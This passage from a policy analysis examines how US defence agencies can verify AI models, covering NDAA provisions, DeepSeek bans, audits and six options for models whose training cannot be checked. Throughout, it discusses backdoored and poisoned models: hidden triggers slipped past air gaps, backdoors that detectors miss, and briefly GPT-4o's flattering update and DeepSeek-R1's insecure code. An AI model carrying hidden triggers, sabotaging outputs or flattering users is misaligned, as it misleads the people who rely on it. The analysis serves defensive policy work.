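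An agency could use such terms to get the right to examine a developer's training data in confidence. However, Congress provided the terms "for consideration" by agency heads, who can leave them out. A contract also binds only the company that signs it. A contractor that builds a tool on a downloaded model can't grant access to training data it never had.

The same section requires each agency to adopt a policy of sharing AI components with other intelligence agencies that use similar systems. These components include custom code, models and weights, "whether agency-developed or procured". Sharing could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it could also spread a faulty or compromised model through several agencies. The section doesn't specify that an agency should share records of its own fine-tuning along with the weights. Without those records, the receiving agency would know as little about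 the fine-tuning as it knows about the original developer's training.

### Security rules for contractors

Section 1513 of the act comes closest to addressing the worry about backdoors. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that it requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on a framework of security standards for AI. The framework must cover insider threats, adversarial tampering and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that the resulting practices bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

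Good rules would make it harder for a saboteur to reach the training data or the weights. They would not reveal whether someone had already done so, and they may not apply to the company that trained the model. For example, a contractor running Meta's Llama on a military server would have to guard its own copy, but Meta might have no duty under that contract to show how it protected the training run.

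Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment. Basumallik and colleagues list only one date for section 1513, 16 June 2026, when a progress report to Congress was due.

### The Pentagon's assessment framework

Section 1533 covers the whole Defense Department. It required the department to set up a team by 1 June 2026 under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, and must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department may buy. The department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

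According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework has to include performance standards, testing procedures, methods of validation, security requirements, compliance with ethical principles, and "development documentation". The last item gives officials their best basis in the act for demanding training records. But the phrase is loose enough to cover both OpenAI's brief description of its data for gpt-oss and the complete record that Ai2 published for Olmo 3. The team will have to decide which is enough, and whether that depends on how the department will use the model.

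Congress also let the Pentagon set the pass marks. This is sensible because a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but it means a system could meet the law's requirements by passing an easy assessment.

The duty to assess also depends on the number of users. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing are excluded. Lilt's translation contract, which gives access to "hundreds" of service members, may or may not meet that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious consequences, may have only a few users. It is unclear how far the framework will apply to them.

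A model installed on a classified network soon after the May 2026 agreements could run for about 20 months before its assessment was due in January 2028. Developers can release new versions much faster than that; Z.ai took two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. By the time of the assessment, an agency may well have replaced its model or, with a service like Palantir's, retrained it many times.

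### Bans on DeepSeek

In Section 1532, Congress required the defence secretary to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices within 30 days, by 17 January 2026. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the term means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that founded it. It also covers AI developed by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI in work for the department, but the section doesn't stop them from using it for other customers.

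For intelligence agencies, section 6604 required the Director of National Intelligence to write removal rules by 16 February 2026. Its definition is narrower than section 1532's, covering "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". Section 1532 plainly covers a set of DeepSeek's weights running on an air-gapped server, because the weights are AI that DeepSeek developed. The weights are less clearly an "application or service". The difference could matter at the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department.

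Neither ban automatically applies to other Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba. Section 1532 has a second category for companies that are on certain US government lists, or are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress required the secretary only to "consider" guidance excluding their models where they pose a risk to national security. If the secretary issues that guidance, contractors must follow it too.

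The secretary can also waive the ban case by case for reasons that include scientific research, testing for national security, counterterrorism and "mission critical functions". The secretary must then take whatever steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the risk. Section 6604 likewise calls for exceptions for research and national security. Testing like CAISI's can therefore continue, and an agency with a strong operational reason could get permission to use the model for real work.

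A ban based on the developer's identity is simple to apply to a file with DeepSeek's name on it, but harder to apply to derived models. DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B is based on Meta's weights, but DeepSeek trained it, so section 1532 covers it. It is less clear whether the section covers an American company's fine-tuned version of R1, because it includes any "successor" to DeepSeek's AI without defining the word. If the American company instead trained its own model to imitate R1's answers, that model would seem to fall outside the ban, even though it might have learned the same behaviours.

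### How the provisions compare with the four questions

| Provision | What it requires | Question it bears on | Demand for the training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6603 | Testing standards for models used by intelligence agencies | Does it do the task? | Only if officials interpret "transparency" or "trustworthiness" that way |
| Section 6602 | Optional contract terms, including rights related to data sets | What was it trained on? | None, but an agency could negotiate for access |
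| Section 1513 | Security practices for AI contractors | Is the file the one released? Does it hide behaviour? (prevention only) | Not among the listed requirements |
| Section 1533 | A framework for assessing the Pentagon's models | Does it do the task? Perhaps, what was it trained on? | Depends on what counts as "development documentation" |
| Sections 1532 and 6604 | Removal of DeepSeek's products | None of the four; the test is who made it | None |

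Congress allowed 30 or 60 days for action against DeepSeek and about a year and a half for a framework to assess everything else. Part of this gap is reasonable, because removing a named company's products is much easier than developing a framework. Because of the gap, the firmest legal test for a model on a defence network for most of 2026 and 2027 concerns the developer's name and nationality.

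### The bills for 2027

Congress has been working on a defence bill and an intelligence bill for 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its intelligence bill on 20 May 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the intelligence bill on 20 July (Vance, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, 2026).

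On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes the Intelligence Authorization Act as one of its nine divisions. Neither act had become law by then. Smith reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) that the House Rules Committee would take up the text the next day, but that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

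The Senate committee's version of the intelligence bill would create a new kind of ban. Section 711 of U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is about sexual images of children and intimate images of people who did not consent to them. It would apply to a specific model in either of two situations:

- The head of an intelligence agency, or someone the head appoints, confirms that the model fails NIST's guidelines on such material.
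- The agency confirms that a federal court has found that the model generated it.

Agencies and their contractors would have 180 days to remove the model from national security systems. They could keep it if the agency added safeguards and certified them as sufficient, or if the agency's head issued a waiver for national security or research. The agency could also give the provider a chance to fix the problem.

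Unlike the DeepSeek bans, section 711 depends on what a model produces, so it could apply to an American model as easily as to a Chinese one. Applying it would not require finding out what the model was trained on.

The section would also be awkward to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can alter. If a court found that a criminal's fine-tuned copy of a model had produced illegal images, an agency would have to decide whether its own unaltered copy was the same "specific" model. The provider's chance to fix the problem also suits closed models better. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but the agency would have to install it or add the safeguards itself.

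Section 703 of the Senate bill would set up a process for reviewing how agencies test AI, so that the methods stay suited to the systems' abilities and effects. It would set up another for tracking incidents in which someone compromises an AI system. The Director would also have to consider requiring agencies to document AI agents that use another agency's information, including by supplying "model and system cards". These cards are normally the developer's own summary, so their contents would depend on what the developer chose to disclose.

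Section 702 mentions training data explicitly, but only in a report about AI used to help select military targets. The report would have to explain whether and how agencies tell users about a tool's limits, including the cutoff date of its training data. That date would warn an analyst that a model may lack information about a recent event, but it would not show what data the developer used to train it.

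The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. If one unit discovered a trigger, such a programme could help warn others running the same weights. The draft also proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" to approve, secure and install models more quickly on the department's platforms.

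### Pressure for speed

The administration has pushed in the same direction as that last proposal. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, three weeks after the defence act became law. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

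National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That period ended on 3 October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the purchasing changes with the framework, and they doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight if it causes delay.

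Even in a fast purchase, staff can verify a signature, compare hashes and run automated translation tests overnight. Examining a developer's training data, or repeating parts of a training run, takes much longer and needs the developer's help. When a purchasing process is built for speed, staff will therefore tend to answer only the first two of the four questions. An instruction to bring in "the most advanced" models also puts smaller, fully open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus at a disadvantage.

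Outsiders can't see what checks the Pentagon applied to the companies it chose in May. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) asked for the full terms, the criteria the department used to select Reflection before the company had released a model, and the internal tests the department uses to compare the accuracy of providers' models. Most of the other questions concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. None was about training data or hidden behaviour, so full answers would omit much of what determines whether a model can be trusted.

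The government also has a channel for examining models before the public gets them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to tell whether it covers open-weight models. Early review would be especially useful for those models, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. It is also feasible, since CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

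### The court ruling on Anthropic

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The ruling bears on who should hold a model's weights. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

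A government that accepts the court's reasoning has reason to prefer weights it holds itself, because the developer can't alter a copy on an air-gapped network. But holding the weights removes only the developer's influence after delivery. The developer still chose the data and ran the training before release, and could have planted any behaviour it wanted then.

When an agency downloads the weights, the results of those choices no longer change. If it then pays a contractor to keep retraining the model on the network, it again gives a vendor continuing influence.

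Taken literally, the argument would also apply to every other company that provides a closed model and controls its updates, yet the Pentagon still uses such models from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic differed in insisting on limits to the military's use of Claude, and Warren described the litigation as the department trying to escape restrictions it had already agreed to. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of a general policy favouring open weights than its reasoning might suggest.

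Courts have also reached conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, according to The Next Web, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Outside the United States

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Developers who release models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the article's other paperwork, but they must still publish the summary. American law has no equivalent disclosure duty.

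The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry may still benefit from it, because an open-weight model that is also on the civilian market should come with a published summary of its training data. The ministry could use the summary to learn roughly where the data came from, and could reject a model whose developer won't disclose even that. The G7's AI bill of materials covers training data in more detail than the European summary or any of the American provisions, but it is voluntary.

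Switzerland has shown that a country can also obtain a training record by producing the model itself. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which trained Apertus. A Swiss agency that wanted to search the model's training data for signs of tampering would not have to negotiate with a foreign company or rely on that company's summary.

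## Policy options for models that cannot be fully verified

An agency can prove that a weights file is the one the developer released, and it can measure how well the model does a task. It usually can't establish what the model was trained on or whether it has hidden behaviours, but it still has to decide whether to install the model and what staff may use it for. It has six broad options: exclude models by country of origin, require the training record as a condition of the contract, have cleared evaluators inspect that record in confidence, use fully open models or train one itself, limit the model's uses according to the harm an error could do, or accept the model based on testing alone.

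The right policy depends on what the model will be used for. Suppose an agency installs an American open-weight model whose developer signs its files but keeps the training data private. One office wants the model to translate intercepted messages, another to write software, and a third to rank possible targets for a strike. All three would run the same weights, but a bad translation of a routine message would do far less harm than a wrong entry at the top of a target list.

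### What an air gap prevents

An air gap stops data from leaving over a network. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model over the internet can carry up to 100,000 words of a user's material to servers in China. The air gap also stops the developer from remotely altering the model or switching it off after delivery.

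Running a model locally does not change what it has already learned. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article about American policy on Chinese models, accepts that running a model locally prevents data loss and remote manipulation, but points out that the local copy still gives slanted answers and writes insecure code. The slant can extend to subjects with no direct link to China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

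An air gap does not keep triggers out either. Intelligence staff carry foreign messages and documents across it every day as part of their job, so someone who knows a trigger can put it in a message and wait for the agency to collect it. A backdoor meant to steal data would mostly fail, because the attacker has no connection through which to receive the data. But a backdoor that makes the model omit a sentence from a translation, or write a security flaw into a program, does damage without sending anything out.

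### Excluding models by country of origin

Congress has already excluded DeepSeek's models from defence networks, and some members want a much wider rule. In June 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China backed a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI from any foreign adversary (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A report on DeepSeek, covered by CyberScoop, also recommended that agencies not buy or use Chinese models.

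In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

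The main justification for excluding Chinese models is that Chinese law requires companies to help the state with intelligence work, so a Chinese developer might have to plant something in a model if told to. That is a reason to consider a Chinese model riskier before anyone tests it, but exclusion answers none of the four questions. The rule is easy to apply to a file with the developer's name on it and harder to apply to models derived from that file, especially distilled ones. Exclusion may also reduce performance. The joint report itself finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance that buyers want.

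Fedasiuk opposes a general ban on Chinese models. He thinks nobody could enforce one because dozens of websites carry copies, and that it would also cover thousands of derivatives made by people with no connection to China's security services. Just Security adds that a ban without published test results would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Both are mainly discussing the whole economy, but staff on a classified network install few models, and an official can approve each one. Fedasiuk himself calls some of the bans on government use a sensible start.

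The rule's bigger weakness is that it does nothing about the models it lets in. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Anybody who can publish web pages could try this on an American developer that trains on the web. A supporter can fairly reply that the rule removes one plausible saboteur and leaves the others to other checks, but that only works if officials don't assume an American developer's model is free of tampering.

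The Commerce Department has designed such bans in two ways. In June 2024 it barred the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to cooperate with Russian intelligence services. In January 2025 it barred a category of products, connected-car technology from Chinese and Russian suppliers. Just Security suggests that test results could determine which models and uses a category-wide ban would cover.

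A milder alternative is to require companies to disclose which models they use. The administration has considered making firms disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. According to Just Security, such labels would mean little without public test results. But an agency could more easily enforce any rule about a model's origin if defence contractors declared which base model they used.

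### Making training records a condition of contract

An agency could refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't hand over its training record, much as the Army turned down a cheaper aircraft because of the Army's requirements for open design. The record would show what the developer says it trained the model on. It would also help the agency look for hidden behaviour, since searching the training data was one of the two most important tools in Anthropic's auditing game.

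At about four bytes per token, the 23.8 trillion tokens of Beam's pretraining data would take up less than 100 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks. Searching the data would be harder than storing it, because a few hundred doctored documents could be scattered among billions of others and staff would need some idea of what to look for.

Fedasiuk proposes a weaker duty, under which the Commerce Department would require provenance documents and scans for known signs of poisoning from the websites that distribute models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), however, accept in *Beyond the Binary* that developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a model, such as protecting a competitive advantage or people's privacy. A company that regards its choice of data as its main advantage might rather lose the contract than disclose it, and the agency could end up with a weaker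 model.

A supplier's refusal to disclose training data matters less to an agency with more buying power. The Pentagon has agreements with eight suppliers, so one refusal would not leave it without AI, and NVIDIA already publishes large parts of Nemotron's data. A small agency that downloads a model for free has no such leverage because it has no contract with the developer.

A developer could also hand over a false record. Unless the developer kept verifiable records during the training run, the agency couldn't tell whether documents were missing. Disclosure works much better against sabotage that the developer doesn't know about. If an outsider poisoned web pages that the developer collected, an honest developer would hand over those pages with everything else.

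### Letting cleared evaluators inspect the records

A developer that won't publish its records may still show them to a few people in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits on this basis. Auditors might work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, under non-disclosure agreements. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a separate team examines confidential files in a "clean room". The paper also calls for governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for defence.

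They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough costs that they describe as very uncertain:

| Level | Length and cost | Evidence | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence, from a sample of systems | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
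| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything the company does, including training data and detailed logs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described audits at AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) as very difficult at best and audits at AAL-4 as infeasible. It said they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. An AAL-1 audit relies largely on what the company tells the auditors, whereas an AAL-2 audit can be good evidence that the company follows its own procedures in the areas the auditors examine. Both would be weak evidence against a backdoor, because even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively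 deceiving the auditors.

Britain has tried confidential inspection on ordinary software. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where evaluators examined its products for the government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how it worked. The centre belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products the evaluators examined. The Huawei centre's 39 staff generally needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

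In 2019 the evaluators identified critical vulnerabilities caused by poor code, and Huawei rewrote some of the code and fixed them all. Li and Soo reported that the oversight board ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects it had found. By contrast, outsiders have not established why DeepSeek-R1 writes insecure code, and CrowdStrike could not determine the cause from the weights.

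Despite the inspections, the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020. It also took years to link the source code the evaluators read to the software British networks ran. The NCSC wanted the centre to show routinely that an installed program matched the source code, according to ITPro's *UK gov*, but at that stage the board could give only "limited assurance". In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds. The equivalent check for a model is to repeat its training, and evaluators could realistically repeat only samples of the run.

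Outside events also limited the assurance the centre could give. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in 2020, the NCSC feared it could no longer get enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them.

The most serious objection to inspecting a model's records is that evaluators see only what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs, and say auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. These measures make hiding information riskier for a large company whose staff might talk, but would do less to catch one careful insider.

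### Using fully open models or training a government model

An agency using a fully open model such as Olmo 3 or Apertus can search the training data, compare intermediate versions and ask outside researchers for help, without having to negotiate for the training record. If the agency learns of a trigger, it can look for the documents that introduced it. An attacker can still poison the model by studying the published collection methods and putting pages where the developer will collect them.

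The main objection to fully open models is that they are less capable. Beam has about seven times as many weights as the largest Apertus and about 16 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. The difference in computation per word is smaller than those ratios suggest, because Beam uses only a few of its experts at a time. The performance gap will vary by task. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but fell far behind on long programming jobs, and a fully open model would probably show the same pattern. An agency can measure the gap on its own work before deciding whether it matters.

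A government could train a larger model itself. Reflection's two main training stages for Beam used about 11 million processor-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that comes to about $55 million, excluding staff, data, trial runs and failures. A defence ministry could afford this, but would have to keep paying because a model falls behind within months.

Support for American open models is broad. The House Homeland Security Committee lists building an American alternative first among its recommendations, and more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to defend access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). Agencies would gain much more from such models if they came with their training records.

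A government could use its own model for the few tasks where a hidden fault would do the most harm and commercial models for the rest, so its model wouldn't need to be the most capable at everything. Training the model in-house would also let officials keep tamper-evident records from the first step, which nobody can produce afterwards. Officials would still have to trust their own staff and contractors, but they could at least vet them.

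### Limiting use by the harm an error could do

Instead of trying to find out whether a model is safe, an agency can restrict what happens if it isn't. This doesn't answer any of the four questions, but it makes a wrong answer to them less costly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, include the setting in which a model runs among four factors that determine its risk, because the risk can change a great deal while the model stays the same. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the acceptance of open-weight models. The principle is a familiar one in security engineering, and the usual tools apply:

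- Least privilege: the software that runs the model gets only the access its task needs. A translation service can read incoming messages and write translations. It can't open other files, send email or start programs.
- Separation of networks: the model and anything it produces stay on a section of the network from which a fault can't easily spread. New code runs on test machines first.
- Human approval: a qualified person decides before anything irreversible happens, with enough time and independent information to disagree.
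- Logging: the system records each input and output, the hash of the model and the name of whoever approved the result. If someone discovers a trigger a year later, staff can find the messages that contained it and translate them again.

Human checking is labour-intensive, but it can catch things that testing before installation misses. If a backdoor drops a sentence from five of the 100,000 messages a service translates each day, linguists who recheck a random 1% have about a 5% chance of seeing an affected message on any given day. Over 60 days, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 95%, provided the linguists notice the missing sentence. Checking 1,000 messages a day would take ten people if each can manage 100.

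These limits have to come from the system around the model. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer who wants a model that rarely refuses can't also rely on its refusals to prevent misuse.

Just Security points out that uses change, which is a problem for any policy that sorts them by risk. Code written for a start-up may later belong to a defence contractor. Similarly, a translation that an analyst ordered for background reading may end up in a file that supports a strike. An agency can reduce this drift by enforcing limits through permissions rather than written guidance, and by labelling the model's output as unchecked. It can't eliminate the problem, because people copy and summarise text.

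### Accepting a model after testing alone

A Just Security article comes close to proposing this as the general rule. It recommends that the government develop testing standards with American developers, and any model that passed would count as safe, whatever its origin. It estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust capacity to evaluate models regularly. The standards could start as voluntary guidance and later become a condition of federal contracts, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information.

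Relying on testing alone is already normal in less secret settings. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. An agency shouldn't assume that its cloud provider has done the testing. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

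Testing can show whether a model does the task, and the same tests apply to American and Chinese models. It can also measure slant, insecure code and resistance to hijacking, if the testers think of the right inputs. Just Security lists backdoors among the things tests can measure, but Fedasiuk writes that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor". The experiments support Fedasiuk, because detectors that score perfectly on one kind of backdoor can do little better than guessing on a slightly different kind.

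A tested model is much safer than an untested one because ordinary errors are common and tests find them. No one knows how many released models contain a deliberate backdoor, if any do. An agency that accepts a model on tests alone therefore assumes that sabotage is rare or that its consequences would be tolerable, which is reasonable if the model is used for drafting letters.

### Who fixes an installed model

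Model weights on an air-gapped server do not receive automatic fixes. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users too much, OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way because existing copies remain in use whatever the developer does.

The developer may publish a better version, but licences such as MIT don't oblige it to. Tse and colleagues add that a fix reaches only those users who choose to adopt it. On a classified network, adopting it means checking the signature, carrying the new file across the air gap, testing the model again and keeping the old version in case the new one is worse. The inference code also needs security updates.

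An agency can also have a contractor repair the model through fine-tuning. CSIS notes that access to the weights also helps contractors diagnose new problems. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless and nobody intends it, so the model needs to be tested again after every repair.

Delay is riskier for open weights in one respect, because an adversary can download the same model and practise hijacking it in private for as long as the agency keeps using it. A version fine-tuned on secret records may respond differently, which gives some protection, but an attack developed on the public version might still work.

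Government restrictions could cut off the supply of new versions. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), China was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, while the United States seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to its trade blacklist. An installed model would keep working, but its users would have to maintain it without the developer.

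Replacing a component that has lost its support can take years, as it did with Huawei's equipment in Britain. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board and British operators objected to an old operating system in Huawei's products. By the end of 2020, staff had updated or replaced about half the affected circuit boards and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix. Replacing a weights file is quicker than visiting equipment around the country, but an agency may have built many tools and procedures around one model's behaviour.

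### How closed models compare

A government customer may know as much about a closed model as about an open-weight one. A vendor that won't publish its training data may show them to a government customer under contract, and it has a commercial reason to satisfy that customer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model for free gets the weights and whatever documents come with them. NVIDIA and Reflection offer the Pentagon both open weights and an agreement, so the Pentagon could ask them for their records, as it could ask OpenAI.

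Closed models also tend to have a simpler modification history. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified several times by different people, sometimes in different countries, and that any of these modifications could introduce harmful behaviour. An agency that takes an open model directly from its developer avoids most of this risk.

The disadvantage of a closed service is that the vendor can change the model after an agency has tested it. An overnight update might correct a fault or introduce one. This risk is much smaller when the vendor installs a copy on the government's isolated network, because someone must carry each update in. A contract can fix the version and require notice of changes. The agency would still usually lack the access it needs to inspect the model's internals or search thoroughly for triggers.

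Holding a model's weights doesn't always end the commercial relationship with its developer. Just Security describes a clause in Kimi K3's licence that requires large companies offering the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, on terms their customers might never see.

Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the Pentagon has chosen a mix of open and closed suppliers. This protects it against losing access to a particular model, but less against hidden behaviour, because each office may still rely on a single model.

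### One model, three uses

The table applies the six options to the agency with the signed American model and the private training data.

| Option | Translating messages | Writing code | Ranking targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude by country | Lets the model in without examining it | Lets the model in; would keep out DeepSeek-R1 | Lets the model in; far too weak |
| Records by contract | Useful if translations will support decisions | Useful for finding insecure examples in the data | Necessary, but not proof |
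| Confidential inspection | More than routine work needs | Worth paying for if the code will run critical systems | Needed at a level that auditors can't yet provide |
| Fully open or government model | A good replacement if it translates well enough | A likely loss of quality on long jobs | The best available record, though hidden behaviour remains possible |
| Limits on use | Enough for sorting messages, with random rechecks | Enough if people review and test every program | Enough only if the ranking doesn't decide what people look at |
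| Testing alone | Enough for background reading | Not enough | Not enough |

For translation, the agency can test the model on thousands of its own messages and have linguists judge the results. Tests and random rechecks are probably sufficient if analysts use the output only to decide which messages a linguist should read. But if someone would otherwise act on the translation alone, a linguist should read the original first, whatever the agency knows about the model.

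Code needs more assurance because a flawed program may keep running long after the agency has removed the model that wrote it. Programmers can review the source code, though, even if nobody can read the model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote vulnerable code in CrowdStrike's tests even when the prompts contained no politically sensitive words, so an agency needs this review whether or not it fears sabotage. Reviewers may miss a subtle flaw, so for software that controls weapons or protects secrets, the agency should also want the model's training record, or a different model that comes with one.

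Ranking targets is the hardest case, partly because there is little data to test against. An agency may have only a few hundred past examples with known right answers. By the 3/n rule, a model that made no errors on 300 of them could still have an error rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. Future examples may also differ substantially from past ones.

Human approval is weaker here as well. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 sites and officers examine the top 20. They may notice a school wrongly ranked near the top, but they won't see a missile launcher wrongly ranked 600th. Checking a random 50 of the other 980 sites would give them about a 5% chance of finding the launcher.

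None of the six options, alone or combined, currently gives enough assurance to use this model to select the sites officers consider. The agency could still use it to summarise reports about each site, with links to the originals, while officers draw up the list themselves. If officers need an automatic ranking, they could use a short formula whose factors they have chosen and can read. The formula might rank sites less well on average, but officers could find out why any site was ranked where it was.
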